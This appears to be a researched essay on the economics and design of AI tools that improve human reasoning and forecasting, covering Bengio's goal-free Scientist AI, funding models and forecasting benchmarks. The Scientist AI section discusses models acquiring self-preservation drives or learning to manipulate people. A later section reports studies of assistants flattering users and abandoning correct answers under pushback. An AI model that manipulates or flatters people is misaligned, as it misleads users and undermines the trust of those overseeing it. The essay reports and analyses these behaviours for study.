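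Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor. Developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts, though the market research firm IDC (2026) pointed out that this would not replace Cursor's model selection, billing and routing.

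OpenAI extended Grok Build's access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that made its GPT-6 models available in the product. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

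OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner, so this isn't clear evidence that laboratories will cut off tools for competing with them. But IDC concluded that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue to control how its strongest models reach developers. The notice period was only 11 weeks.

Cursor could cope because it had other suppliers, millions of users and a rich owner. A small company whose forecaster runs on one model would have to rewrite its prompts, recalibrate the system and build a new track record before a ministry should trust it again. The company could prepare by running every question on a second model, but that would roughly double its fees.

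### Open-weight models, narrow models and checkable steps

Open-weight models offer the simplest protection against losing a supplier. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a builder can keep running a copy whatever the developer later decides. Capable open-weight models exist in 2026, but they generally trail the best closed models.

The builder also has to pay for hardware. If a suitable server rents for $25 an hour, it costs $219,000 a year, however little it is used. A builder that would otherwise pay a laboratory $0.50 per forecast would need about 1,200 forecasts a day to break even, many more than one ministry is likely to request. A builder that ran its own copy would send no fees or usage data to a laboratory. But anyone can put the same model in an agent scaffold or train it further, and its developer can't recall it.

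Narrow models are harder to turn into agents because they lack most of the necessary skills. A model trained only on hospital and virus data might forecast winter admissions, but it couldn't email a manufacturer. It also couldn't read a vaccine trial report, which helps explain why most of the best AI forecasters run on general models.

The small forecasting models that Turtel, Chandak and their colleagues trained in 2025 take little compute to run, but training them took tens of thousands of questions. They also began as general language models, so they are less narrow than they look. Even a truly narrow model could become part of an agent that, for example, uses the model's admissions forecast to decide how many doses to order.

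A third approach breaks an AI's reasoning into steps that people can check. Forethought expects research on such methods to benefit understanding more than building, because they help most where real-world feedback is scarce. Suppose a vaccine forecast depends on 20 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is only 67%, but an official can look for the weakest step and check it. This takes extra computing power and, above all, the official's time.

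A system is easier to supervise when people can check its steps, but it can still be an agent. X's AI note writer works in separate stages that its developers can monitor, yet it submits notes without anyone approving them first.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a powerful model with no goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop this model, called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the dangers of current models to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to steer them.

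Their design first separates claims from facts in the training data. If a manufacturer announces that its vaccine prevents 90% of hospital admissions, the data record as fact only that the manufacturer said so on a certain date. The claim itself becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs can count as facts.

A model called the Predictor then estimates how likely any statement is to be true, given the data. It can answer immediately or use an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements, such as "the trial enrolled enough people over 65". The Predictor also estimates the probability of each of these, so a person can inspect the reasoning.

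Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where H is a harm that people have specified and Q is the Predictor's estimate of its probability. The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a set threshold. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 1.5%, Δ is about 0.41, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would withhold it.

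The most important rule is that developers may never reward or select a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They can train it to predict the consequences of an action, and can include observed consequences in the data for a later training run. But they cannot reward it for improving an official's decisions, even though that would be the most direct way to train a good adviser. The rule makes the Predictor somewhat less useful as an adviser, but it removes an incentive to manipulate people.

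Bengio and colleagues support this design with a mathematical bound. At any point in training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is an upper bound on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short if we assume that such a C exists. It is harder to show that both numbers are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

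They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the Predictor has to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20000 would make them all. They stress that their proof doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single tendency to underestimate slow, cumulative harm could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had that tendency, R could be around one in a million.

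Even a system that only forecasts may have to choose an outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability q of a vaccine shortage causes hoarding, so that the actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 40% would remain correct once published. In other situations, a reassuring forecast and an alarming one might each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding code choose between them by criteria that people can audit, such as which is safer. That is sensible, but the system would then be influencing events as well as predicting them.

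Scientist AI is far from a finished product. The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no completed algorithm, and its accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million for researchers and computing power, while SpaceX paid more than 200 times as much for Cursor. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

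LawZero's first application will be a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions by other companies' AI systems and blocks those that seem too dangerous. This could make agents safer, but it might also encourage companies to use more of them. It would do little to help officials reason unless LawZero also built tools for them.

Anyone with access to the Predictor could also turn it into an agent. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. They hope to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, but a builder can add both back. In an online critique, Raymond D notes that a model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs as moves. Similarly, a program could draft three offers to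 a vaccine manufacturer, ask the Predictor which is most likely to succeed, and send that one. If the program repeated this until the doses arrived, the ministry would have a purchasing agent.

Bengio doesn't consider this a flaw. According to Wiblin, he believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The goal would be written in code that people can read, and the Predictor would honestly estimate the harm from each action. Such an agent would be safer than one with hidden goals, but the 2026 paper doesn't prove that it would be safe. An agent that searches thousands of plans might find one whose harm the Predictor underestimates, or one that causes a harm nobody thought to specify. The paper's guarantee also doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm. Preventing that would require controlling who can use the model and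 what they can connect it to.

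## Who pays for tools that improve reasoning

A builder can keep its best code private, or run its tool on a second model for safety, only while someone pays for the tool. Customers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI that finds and summarises information for professionals. They seem to spend far less on products meant mainly to make people's judgment more accurate, and far more on agents that write software.

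### Revenue so far

Elicit and Consensus, which search and summarise scientific papers, are about as close as the market comes to a pure epistemic tool. In February 2025, Elicit announced that it had raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, and that more than 400,000 researchers used it every month. The data site GetLatka lists its revenue as $2.1 million in September 2025. That figure is doubtful, because the same page lists Elicit as having no outside investors, but it is close to the nearly $2 million in annualised revenue that Consensus reported in August 2024, when it had over 400,000 monthly users (FirstWord HealthTech, *Consensus Raises $11.5 Million in Series A Funding*). On these figures, each company was earning roughly $5 a year per monthly user.

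Tools that help office workers and lawyers find information earn much more. Glean, which searches a company's internal documents, had $200 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions projected over a year) in December 2025, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back*. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts the figure at $300 million by May 2026 in its report *Glean*. Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026) describes similar growth at Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, from $50 million to $195 million in a year.

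The fairest comparison with agents includes one that doesn't write code. Sacra's *EliseAI* covers a company whose agents answer messages for landlords and clinics.

| Product | Main use | Annualised revenue | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Searching research papers | Nearly $2 million | August 2024 | FirstWord HealthTech |
| Elicit | Searching research papers | $2.1 million | September 2025 | GetLatka |
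| Harvey | Legal research and drafting | $195 million | End of 2025 | Sacra |
| Glean | Searching company documents | $300 million | May 2026 | Sacra |
| EliseAI | Agents for landlords and clinics | $200 million | May 2026 | Sacra |
| Cursor | Coding | Over $1 billion | November 2025 | Company announcement |
| Claude Code | Coding | Over $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Company announcement |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than a thousand times as much as Elicit. But EliseAI, which sells agents for work other than coding, earned less than Glean, which sells a tool. The big gap is therefore between coding and everything else, and agents outside coding don't obviously sell better than tools. Revenue also overstates what some of these companies keep, because Cursor and others pay much of it to the labs whose models they use.

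Glean and Harvey mainly sell time savings. A lawyer who finds a precedent in five minutes instead of an hour notices the benefit immediately, whether or not her advice is better.

Forecasting startups publish little about their revenue. A company with a superior forecaster may earn more by trading on its forecasts than by selling them, and some of these startups' developers bet on prediction markets.

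Prediction markets have attracted large investments. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed in October 2025 to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket and to distribute its data to professional investors. Polymarket's rival Kalshi raised $1 billion that December at a valuation of $11 billion. Anyone can read the prices for free, so traders' fees pay for forecasts that the public can use. But sport made up most of Kalshi's trading volume at the time, and traders have little reason to create a market on whether a particular vaccine will reduce hospital admissions.

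Investors have also backed companies founded on the idea that AI should work with people. Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. It had promised to build systems that collaborate with people rather than focus only on full autonomy, though its first product, Tinker, helps developers customise models. Humans&, whose founders include former Anthropic and xAI researchers, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work together. Famous researchers can clearly raise money for this idea, but finding customers for it is much harder.

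### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public record of whether people use AI to help with their work or to do it for them. An AI classifier sorts anonymised conversations with Claude into five types, which Anthropic (2026) groups into two categories in the March edition. The examples here come from the health ministry's vaccine decision.

| Type | Example | Category |
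|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this trial report" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "Draft the email", then "make it shorter" | Automation |
| Task iteration | An official and Claude rework a briefing together | Augmentation |
| Learning | "Explain why protection fades" | Augmentation |
| Validation | "Check my estimate of winter admissions" | Augmentation |

In January 2025, 56% of conversations on the Claude.ai website counted as augmentation and 41% as automation. By August, automation led by 49% to 47%. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation was ahead again in November, by 52% to 45%, but still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. The trade site PPC Land gives 53% augmentation for February 2026. The latest edition, from June, gives no overall split in its main text.

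Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of that use as automation in September 2025. The share fell sharply by February 2026, but by then much of this traffic came from Claude Code, which breaks each job into small requests that the classifier labels separately. The lower share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that businesses were delegating less.

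These categories don't match the distinction between augmentation tools and autonomous agents. If an official asks for a research report, the conversation counts as automation because her request is directive, even though she reads the report carefully and makes the decision herself. When a salesman spends an hour polishing an advertisement with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even though it hasn't improved anyone's judgment.

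The shares also count every conversation equally, though some earn the seller much more than others. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. A company that charges by the token would earn at least 15 times as much from the app conversation as from the explanation.

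The product affects how much people delegate. Someone writing a blog post on Claude's chat or Cowork products typically goes back and forth 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The difference in autonomy persists when the products run on the same model. So a company could sell a more collaborative product without training a different model, if customers wanted one.

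### Wage budgets and software budgets

Agents can compete for more money than tools can, because an employer pays for a tool on top of the wages of the employee who uses it, whereas an agent that does the whole job can replace the employee. An economic model that Anthropic published in September 2026 relies on this mechanism. In that model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), every task that AI fully automates moves its entire wage bill from labour to capital.

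Suppose the ministry pays an analyst €80,000 a year. A tool that saves her a tenth of her time is worth at most €8,000 a year, while an agent that could do her job as well as she does would be worth up to €80,000. Competition keeps actual prices far below both limits. A price list by Wyse from April 2026 shows Elicit plans from $7 to $49 a month, so even the most expensive plan costs less than 1% of the analyst's salary. Investors still care about the limits because they determine how large a company could become.

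Some evidence suggests that employers pay for AI with money they would otherwise spend on wages. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. The savings would then come from jobs that employers never fill. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample, though, and many of the jobs may involve people who still supervise the AI.

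This argument applies to tools that save time, but a tool that prevents one bad decision could be worth more than the salaries of everyone involved in that decision.

### What good advice is worth

Suppose a company can take on a project that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. Without advice, the project is worth nothing on average. An adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends it half the time, and the projects it recommends succeed 70% of the time, for an average gain of $4 million. Since the company goes ahead only half the time, the advice is worth $2 million per decision. In general,

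V = ½ · (2a − 1) · $10 million

where V is the value of the advice and a is the share of cases in which the adviser is right. At 60% accuracy, V is $1 million. The better adviser is worth a million dollars more every time the company faces such a choice.

To find out which kind of adviser it has, the company has to count right and wrong answers. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a 60% adviser for a better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a 70% adviser. It then needs

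n = ((1.645 · √(0.6 · 0.4) + 0.842 · √(0.7 · 0.3)) / 0.1)²

decisions, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two chances. The answer is about 140. A company that makes four decisions of this size a year would need 35 years. If it never learned how the projects it declined would have turned out, it would need 70.

Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, partly because they can make 140 trades in a week and use the results to judge what the forecasts are worth. A ministry that buys vaccines once a year makes too few purchases to tell whether its tool is worth one million euros or two million.

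Good sellers also suffer when buyers can't judge quality. If half the advisers on the market are right 70% of the time and half are right 60%, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $1.5 million for either. If the better advisers cost $1.6 million to provide, they will leave the market and only the worse ones will remain. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars.

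A seller can demonstrate a tool's quality on questions that already have answers. Elicit tested its product on 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes careful summaries of medical research. It reported that the product found 95% of the relevant studies and extracted data with 96% accuracy. Elicit ran this test itself, but a drug company can repeat it on its own reviews. An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a single tournament, while a human consultant would take years to build such a record. Strategic advice is much harder to test this way, because few strategy memos have a known right answer.

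### Benefits to people who don't pay

A person with a false belief about a vaccine can infect others, and a person who votes based on a false claim helps choose everyone's government. The people who benefit when others hold accurate beliefs usually have no way to pay for that accuracy.

Suppose one of two health policies would be worth €100 more than the other to each of ten million citizens, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding between them. A fact-checker that turns a misinformed vote into an informed one gives the public an expected benefit of €100. The voter's own share is a thousandth of a cent, too little to justify the time it takes to open the app. People also read political news for other reasons, such as interest and a sense of duty, but those motives can be satisfied by lively or agreeable coverage at least as well as by accurate coverage.

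In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide for people who want to do good, 80,000 Hours thinks the market may well produce excellent forecasters for financial trading, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools that forecast other things or help people reason about ethics. Data from the Economic Index fits the prediction about trading. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of business traffic in which Claude monitored markets or proposed investments at least doubled.

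A trader's forecast tends to stay private because it loses its value once others act on it. Much of the trader's profit comes from whoever took the other side of the trade, so financial firms may pay a great deal for accurate forecasts that improve few decisions elsewhere. The public would benefit mainly from the techniques, if other forecasters can copy them.

### When users prefer flattery

Users can also prefer a worse product when a better one is available. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, tested five AI assistants from three companies. When a user asked whether they were sure, the assistants often abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In the human ratings that developers use to train such models, agreement with the user's existing views was among the best predictors of which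 of two answers people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who got the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

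In a third set of experiments, by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased. This is a particular problem for sellers of tools that improve reasoning, because users may see a tool that corrects them as biased.

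The commercial record is more mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. After the full release, many people complained that it praised even terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. So many users missed the old model that the company restored it for paying customers. The episode shows that a company can lose goodwill by removing flattery, but it doesn't prove that users wanted flattery, because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth and style as well as its praise.

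Organisations could choose tools better than individual consumers do, because the person who chooses the tool needn't be the person it flatters. A ministry could test several tools with misleading questions before buying one. But it would probably still ask staff whether they liked the tool before renewing the contract, and their answers would favour a tool that agreed with them.

### Why companies dropped prediction markets

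Companies have had access to internal prediction markets, a good forecasting tool, for decades, but have mostly stopped using them. Employees trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a product launches on time, and the contract's price serves as an estimate of the probability.

These markets often worked. When Hewlett-Packard tried them in the late 1990s, they beat the company's official sales forecast in six of the eight cases where the two could be compared. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, found that markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company all improved on expert forecasts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%. Google nevertheless let its first market lapse, and employees built a new one in 2020.

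Some of the reasons were practical. Someone has to write questions that are precise and useful, and employees have to spend time trading when their managers would rather they did other work. When there are few traders, one person's whim can move the price.

Company politics may have mattered more. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, argues that managers often don't want the information. A manager whose project fails would like to say that nobody could have predicted it, but can't if a market had put the chance of success at 20% for months. Managers also announce ambitious deadlines to motivate their teams, and a public price that contradicts the deadline undermines that effort. On this view, a company might not buy a tool that improves accuracy, even when it would raise profits, because the people who would have to buy it would be worse off.

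An AI forecaster would solve most of the practical problems of an internal prediction market, because it needs no crowd of traders and can answer a hundred questions overnight. But it lacks information that employees have, such as that the engineers have privately given up on the deadline, and gathering that information was much of the reason for having a market. The political problem remains, although a manager can consult an AI forecaster in private, which makes it less threatening than a public market price but also easier to ignore.

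### Ways to charge

Subscriptions suit products that individuals use every week, but they bring in little money per user, and general assistants offer many of the same features. Sacra's *Glean at $200M ARR* reports that Google cut the price of its Gemini assistant from $32 to $14 per user per month by including it in every plan for its office software. A specialist tool has to be visibly better than the assistant its customers already have. General models can also gain the tool's specialist abilities, as happened to Harvey, which abandoned its own legal model after general ones learned to reason about law.

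Large contracts are more promising, and the research assistants are moving towards them. Elicit says it has had more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers. Consensus' *Founding Account Executive* (June 2026) advertised a sales job paying $220,000 to $260,000 a year plus shares. Drug companies suit these tools well because their decisions are expensive and they must be able to show how they reached them. Elicit advertises that its reviews are "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step", which appeals to customers that answer to regulators. But finance research shows that large contracts also attract stronger competitors. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports that sales are growing at the two specialists while Anthropic offers a rival product.

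Elicit now also lets customers' own agents call its services. This could bring in steady revenue, since an agent can run far more searches than a person. It would also turn a tool for helping people reason into a component of agents, and the company's best customers might then care little whether a person can follow the reasoning.

Insurers, like hedge funds, make many similar decisions and learn the results quickly. An insurer that covers thousands of hospitals would see within a year whether a better forecast of winter admissions had improved its prices. Unlike a hedge fund, it also has a reason to share useful warnings with its customers, because it gains when they avoid losses. But insurers care about frequent, measurable losses, while supporters of reasoning tools worry most about rare disasters that no insurer could cover.

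Governments could in principle fund tools whose benefits nobody else will pay for. In the earlier vaccine example, an official who relied partly on her own low estimate gave up an expected gain of €10 million. A tool that changed her mind would have repaid its cost many times over. But none of that gain would have reached her department's software budget, and she would have taken the blame if the trial had failed. Paying a supplier partly by the accuracy of its forecasts would protect the budget against a bad tool, though the supplier would then prefer easy questions unless the ministry chose the questions. Governments could also use taxes and subsidies to change what companies build.

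Donations suit tools that benefit many people but have no natural buyer, such as a public archive of forecasts or a fact-checker that anyone can use. A builder funded by donations doesn't have to please users, but also loses the most obvious sign that anyone finds the tool useful, so a charity can spend years funding a tool that hardly anyone uses.

### Whether demand will grow

Optimists expect agents to create the demand for reasoning tools. As agents do more of the work, people have more of it to direct, check and choose between. Anthropic is an early example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by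 building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* also reports, from the same research, that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, and that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. A tool that helped people make sound decisions faster would be valuable to such a company.

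But a company can also relieve this bottleneck by letting agents wait for people less often. That is cheaper where mistakes are easy to undo, and it is what Gwern predicted. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it builds the agents it uses. Its staff made monitoring tools for themselves, which is evidence that they needed such tools but not yet that there is a market for them.

People seem to stay more involved when the work is more valuable. In the June edition of the Economic Index, chat and Cowork conversations about the tasks of highly paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the tasks of poorly paid ones. The March edition found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated whole tasks less often than newer users and collaborated with Claude more. If experience teaches people to collaborate, demand for augmentation should grow as users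 gain experience. However, early users differ from later ones in many ways, and those who disliked collaborating may have left or moved to Claude Code.

People's stated preferences also favour tools. Over half of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey hoped for a future economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work. About as many hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and those who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their own prospects. These customers would probably buy both collaborative tools and agents that automate work.

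Higher stakes should make people willing to pay more for good advice. If the project in the earlier example could gain or lose $100 million, the better adviser would be worth $10 million more per decision than the worse one. But buyers would still need about 140 decisions to tell the two apart, so higher stakes alone would also enrich sellers of confident, mediocre advice. Demand for accuracy is most likely to grow where a tool can build a public record of accuracy on questions close to the buyer's own. Forecasters of elections and share prices can do that now. A tool that advises on vaccine purchases would first need someone to pay for hundreds of test questions, and any rival whose tool did well on them would benefit too.

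## How far a small funder or company can speed up a tool

A charity could pay for test questions for AI tools that give vaccine advice, which no company selling such a tool wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. The charity's contribution is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a good tool arrives than it would have without the charity's money. That can be far shorter than the time people spend using the tool. If a foundation releases a forecaster in January and a company would have released an equally good one in March, the foundation has made the tool available two months earlier, even if officials use its forecaster for ten years.

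### What shrinks a head start

Forethought warns that market investment or better models may soon have produced the same result without the intervention. One reason is that investors may already have taken the best openings. 80,000 Hours replies that only a handful of projects are building tools for better decisions, while billions of dollars go into more capable agents. But a gap in the market can also mean that nobody would use the product, so a funder has to find out why the gap exists.

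Charitable funding can also displace private investment. Suppose a foundation spends €3 million on a fact-checker, and investors who had planned to spend €2 million on a similar product put their money elsewhere. The foundation has then increased total spending by only €1 million. Forethought suggests that the market might take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough to matter.

Automation can make today's work easy to repeat. In an August 2024 Forethought article, Lukas Finnveden recommended building systems to write and resolve forecasting questions automatically, though he worried that models weren't quite good enough yet. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues' system turned news articles into more than 50,000 questions. Anyone who had spent 2024 writing questions by hand would have lost most of their advantage within about a year.

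The technology underneath a tool can also change, as it did for automated translation. Earlier work on the tool may then be incompatible with the new systems, or may no longer be necessary.

Forethought suggests choosing tools with little commercial appeal, and work that AI can't speed up, such as studies with human participants. It adds that a funder can sometimes use the market by demonstrating a tool so well that companies copy it. Better products would then replace the funder's own, which would be a success but hard to prove.

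### A lead that halves every year

Suppose a grant puts a forecasting tool six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and rivals close half of the remaining gap every year. The lead in months is

L(t) = 6 · (1/2)^t

where t is the number of years since the tool's launch. Suppose also that the grant cost €2 million, and that the ministry faces one big vaccine decision for which each month of lead is worth €1 million. All of these numbers are invented.

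| When the decision comes | Remaining lead | Value of the lead | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 6 months | €6 million | +€4 million |
| After 1 year | 3 months | €3 million | +€1 million |
| After 2 years | 1.5 months | €1.5 million | −€0.5 million |
| After 3 years | 0.75 months | €0.75 million | −€1.25 million |

The grant is worth its cost only if the decision comes within about 19 months. If the ministry needs six months to adopt the tool, the lead will have shrunk to 4.2 months by the time anyone uses it.

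A starting lead of six months is realistic for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised AI forecasters. The startups behind these forecasters keep their lead by constantly improving them, which a funder can't do with a single grant.

The table assumes that a better tool is worth a little more each month. Forethought's argument about the order of capabilities concerns a more abrupt case, in which a tool either can or can't do a crucial job when the danger arrives. A short lead is then worth either a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the danger arrives during it. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in a two-year period, it has a 25% chance of arriving during a six-month lead and about a 6% chance of arriving during a 1.5-month lead.

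A funder who expects the need in two years might therefore do better to wait. Launching the same tool in 18 months would leave a lead of 4.2 months when the need arises, compared with 1.5 months from launching now. Waiting works only if the opportunity still exists by then, and it suits software better than anything that takes years to earn trust.

Forethought also says the lead may last longer if an early tool attracts investment or produces data that improves the next version. 80,000 Hours similarly says that a project can bring later milestones forward even after a rival has overtaken it. If the lead shrank by only a fifth each year, 3.8 months would remain after two years, and the grant in the example would pay for itself for almost five years.

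### Comparing the levers

Forethought lists ways to speed up a tool at almost every stage, from training data to adoption. The table shows how the main ones apply to the ministry's forecaster.

| Lever | What a funder might pay for | What could erase the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Records of past vaccine forecasts and the mistakes in them | Models that generate equally good data |
| Benchmark | Hundreds of new questions about trials, with prizes | Systems that reach the top score or learn tricks specific to the test |
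| Scaffold | Software that searches trial registries and combines estimates | The next frontier model |
| Interface | A page showing officials which assumption matters most | Rivals who copy it |
| Adoption | Staff training and help with procurement rules | A new minister or high staff turnover |
| Trusted standard | An independent body that tests forecasters | A scandal, or a richer rival with its own standard |

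Scaffolds have the best-documented record, because Metaculus runs tournaments and enters its own simple bots, which share one short prompt and differ mainly in their model. The bot running OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 4th, 17th and then 44th out of 45 in three successive quarters. In the last of these, at the start of 2025, the simple bot running o1 came first because it used a newer model, which most competitors had avoided because of its cost. A hobbyist who used only GPT-4o and its smaller version still came 8th, thanks to better prompts and tools. So a good scaffold greatly improved results on the same model, but not as much as switching to a newer model with hardly any scaffold.

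The simple bots have since done worse, and in spring 2026 Metaculus had none in the top ten for the first time. It concluded that builders had learned to use scaffolds better, but some of the apparent benefit of scaffolds may come from newer models. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, while competitors could upgrade theirs. Nine of the ten best-placed builders who answered its survey used GPT-5.4, whereas Metaculus's best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1.

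A scaffold can also lose its lead when its builder shares the code. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a post by one of the competitors, describes the elaborate bot that won an earlier tournament for an entrant called Panshul42, who then published its code. Panshul42 wasn't in the top ten in spring 2026. The competitor who wrote the post doubts that scaffolds matter much in the long run, because many of the easy improvements end up inside the models.

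Data can be harder to copy. According to Hindustan Times, the forecasting startup Mantic gives its system paywalled specialist datasets, and Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits. A large laboratory could buy the same subscriptions, but it would first have to decide that forecasting was worth the effort.

Benchmarks are cheap compared with the systems they test. Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes for forecasting bots, less than the pay Consensus advertised for one salesperson, although staff and professional forecasters add to the cost. Metaculus can also keep adding harder questions about future events, so the test should stay useful longer than a fixed set of problems. Forethought suggests that offering a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

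Increasing adoption may help more than any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best model's Brier score improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025. At that rate, having a model six months earlier improves the score by 0.0075. The official in the earlier vaccine example improved her expected score by 0.024 just by averaging her own estimate with the AI's. Her numbers were made up, but getting someone to consult an AI forecaster at all should usually help more than giving her the next version six months early. In *Telling the Future*, de Neufville similarly suspects that the real challenge is working out how to use accurate forecasts.

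80,000 Hours cites mRNA vaccines as an example of how long a working technology can take to reach use. The technology worked by the mid-2000s, but the first COVID-19 vaccines based on it arrived in late 2020. An institution that has already learned to use one forecaster can switch to a better one much faster than it adopted the first. But adoption is slow, and a small funder may have little influence over how a ministry buys software.

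### Work that larger models won't overtake

Finnveden's 2024 article gives three guidelines for choosing projects that will still matter in a few years. Projects should rely on computation more than on built-in human knowledge, and they should avoid anything others will build better. They should also inform the people who can influence how AI is used for reasoning, particularly those in governments and leading AI companies.

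The guideline on computation comes from the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the observation that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on human expertise. A hand-written twelve-step procedure for judging vaccine trials would probably do worse than a larger model that worked out its own method. A system that generates thousands of test questions becomes more useful as computing power gets cheaper.

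The warning about competition rules out some projects that would clearly help, such as an agent that can operate the ministry's old database for a forecaster. AI companies already have strong reasons to make agents good at using software designed for people. Finnveden is also unenthusiastic about narrow tools, such as one that only finds and combines medical trials. Elicit sells something close to this to drug companies, so a business can succeed with a product that he would not want a charity to fund.

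He recommends benchmarks, automatic question writing, and research on how people can elicit knowledge from AI. He also recommends experiments, which he considers urgent, to test which arguments lead people towards the truth. Researchers can test a model on past events by keeping the outcomes out of its training data, but they can't do the same with people who already know what happened.

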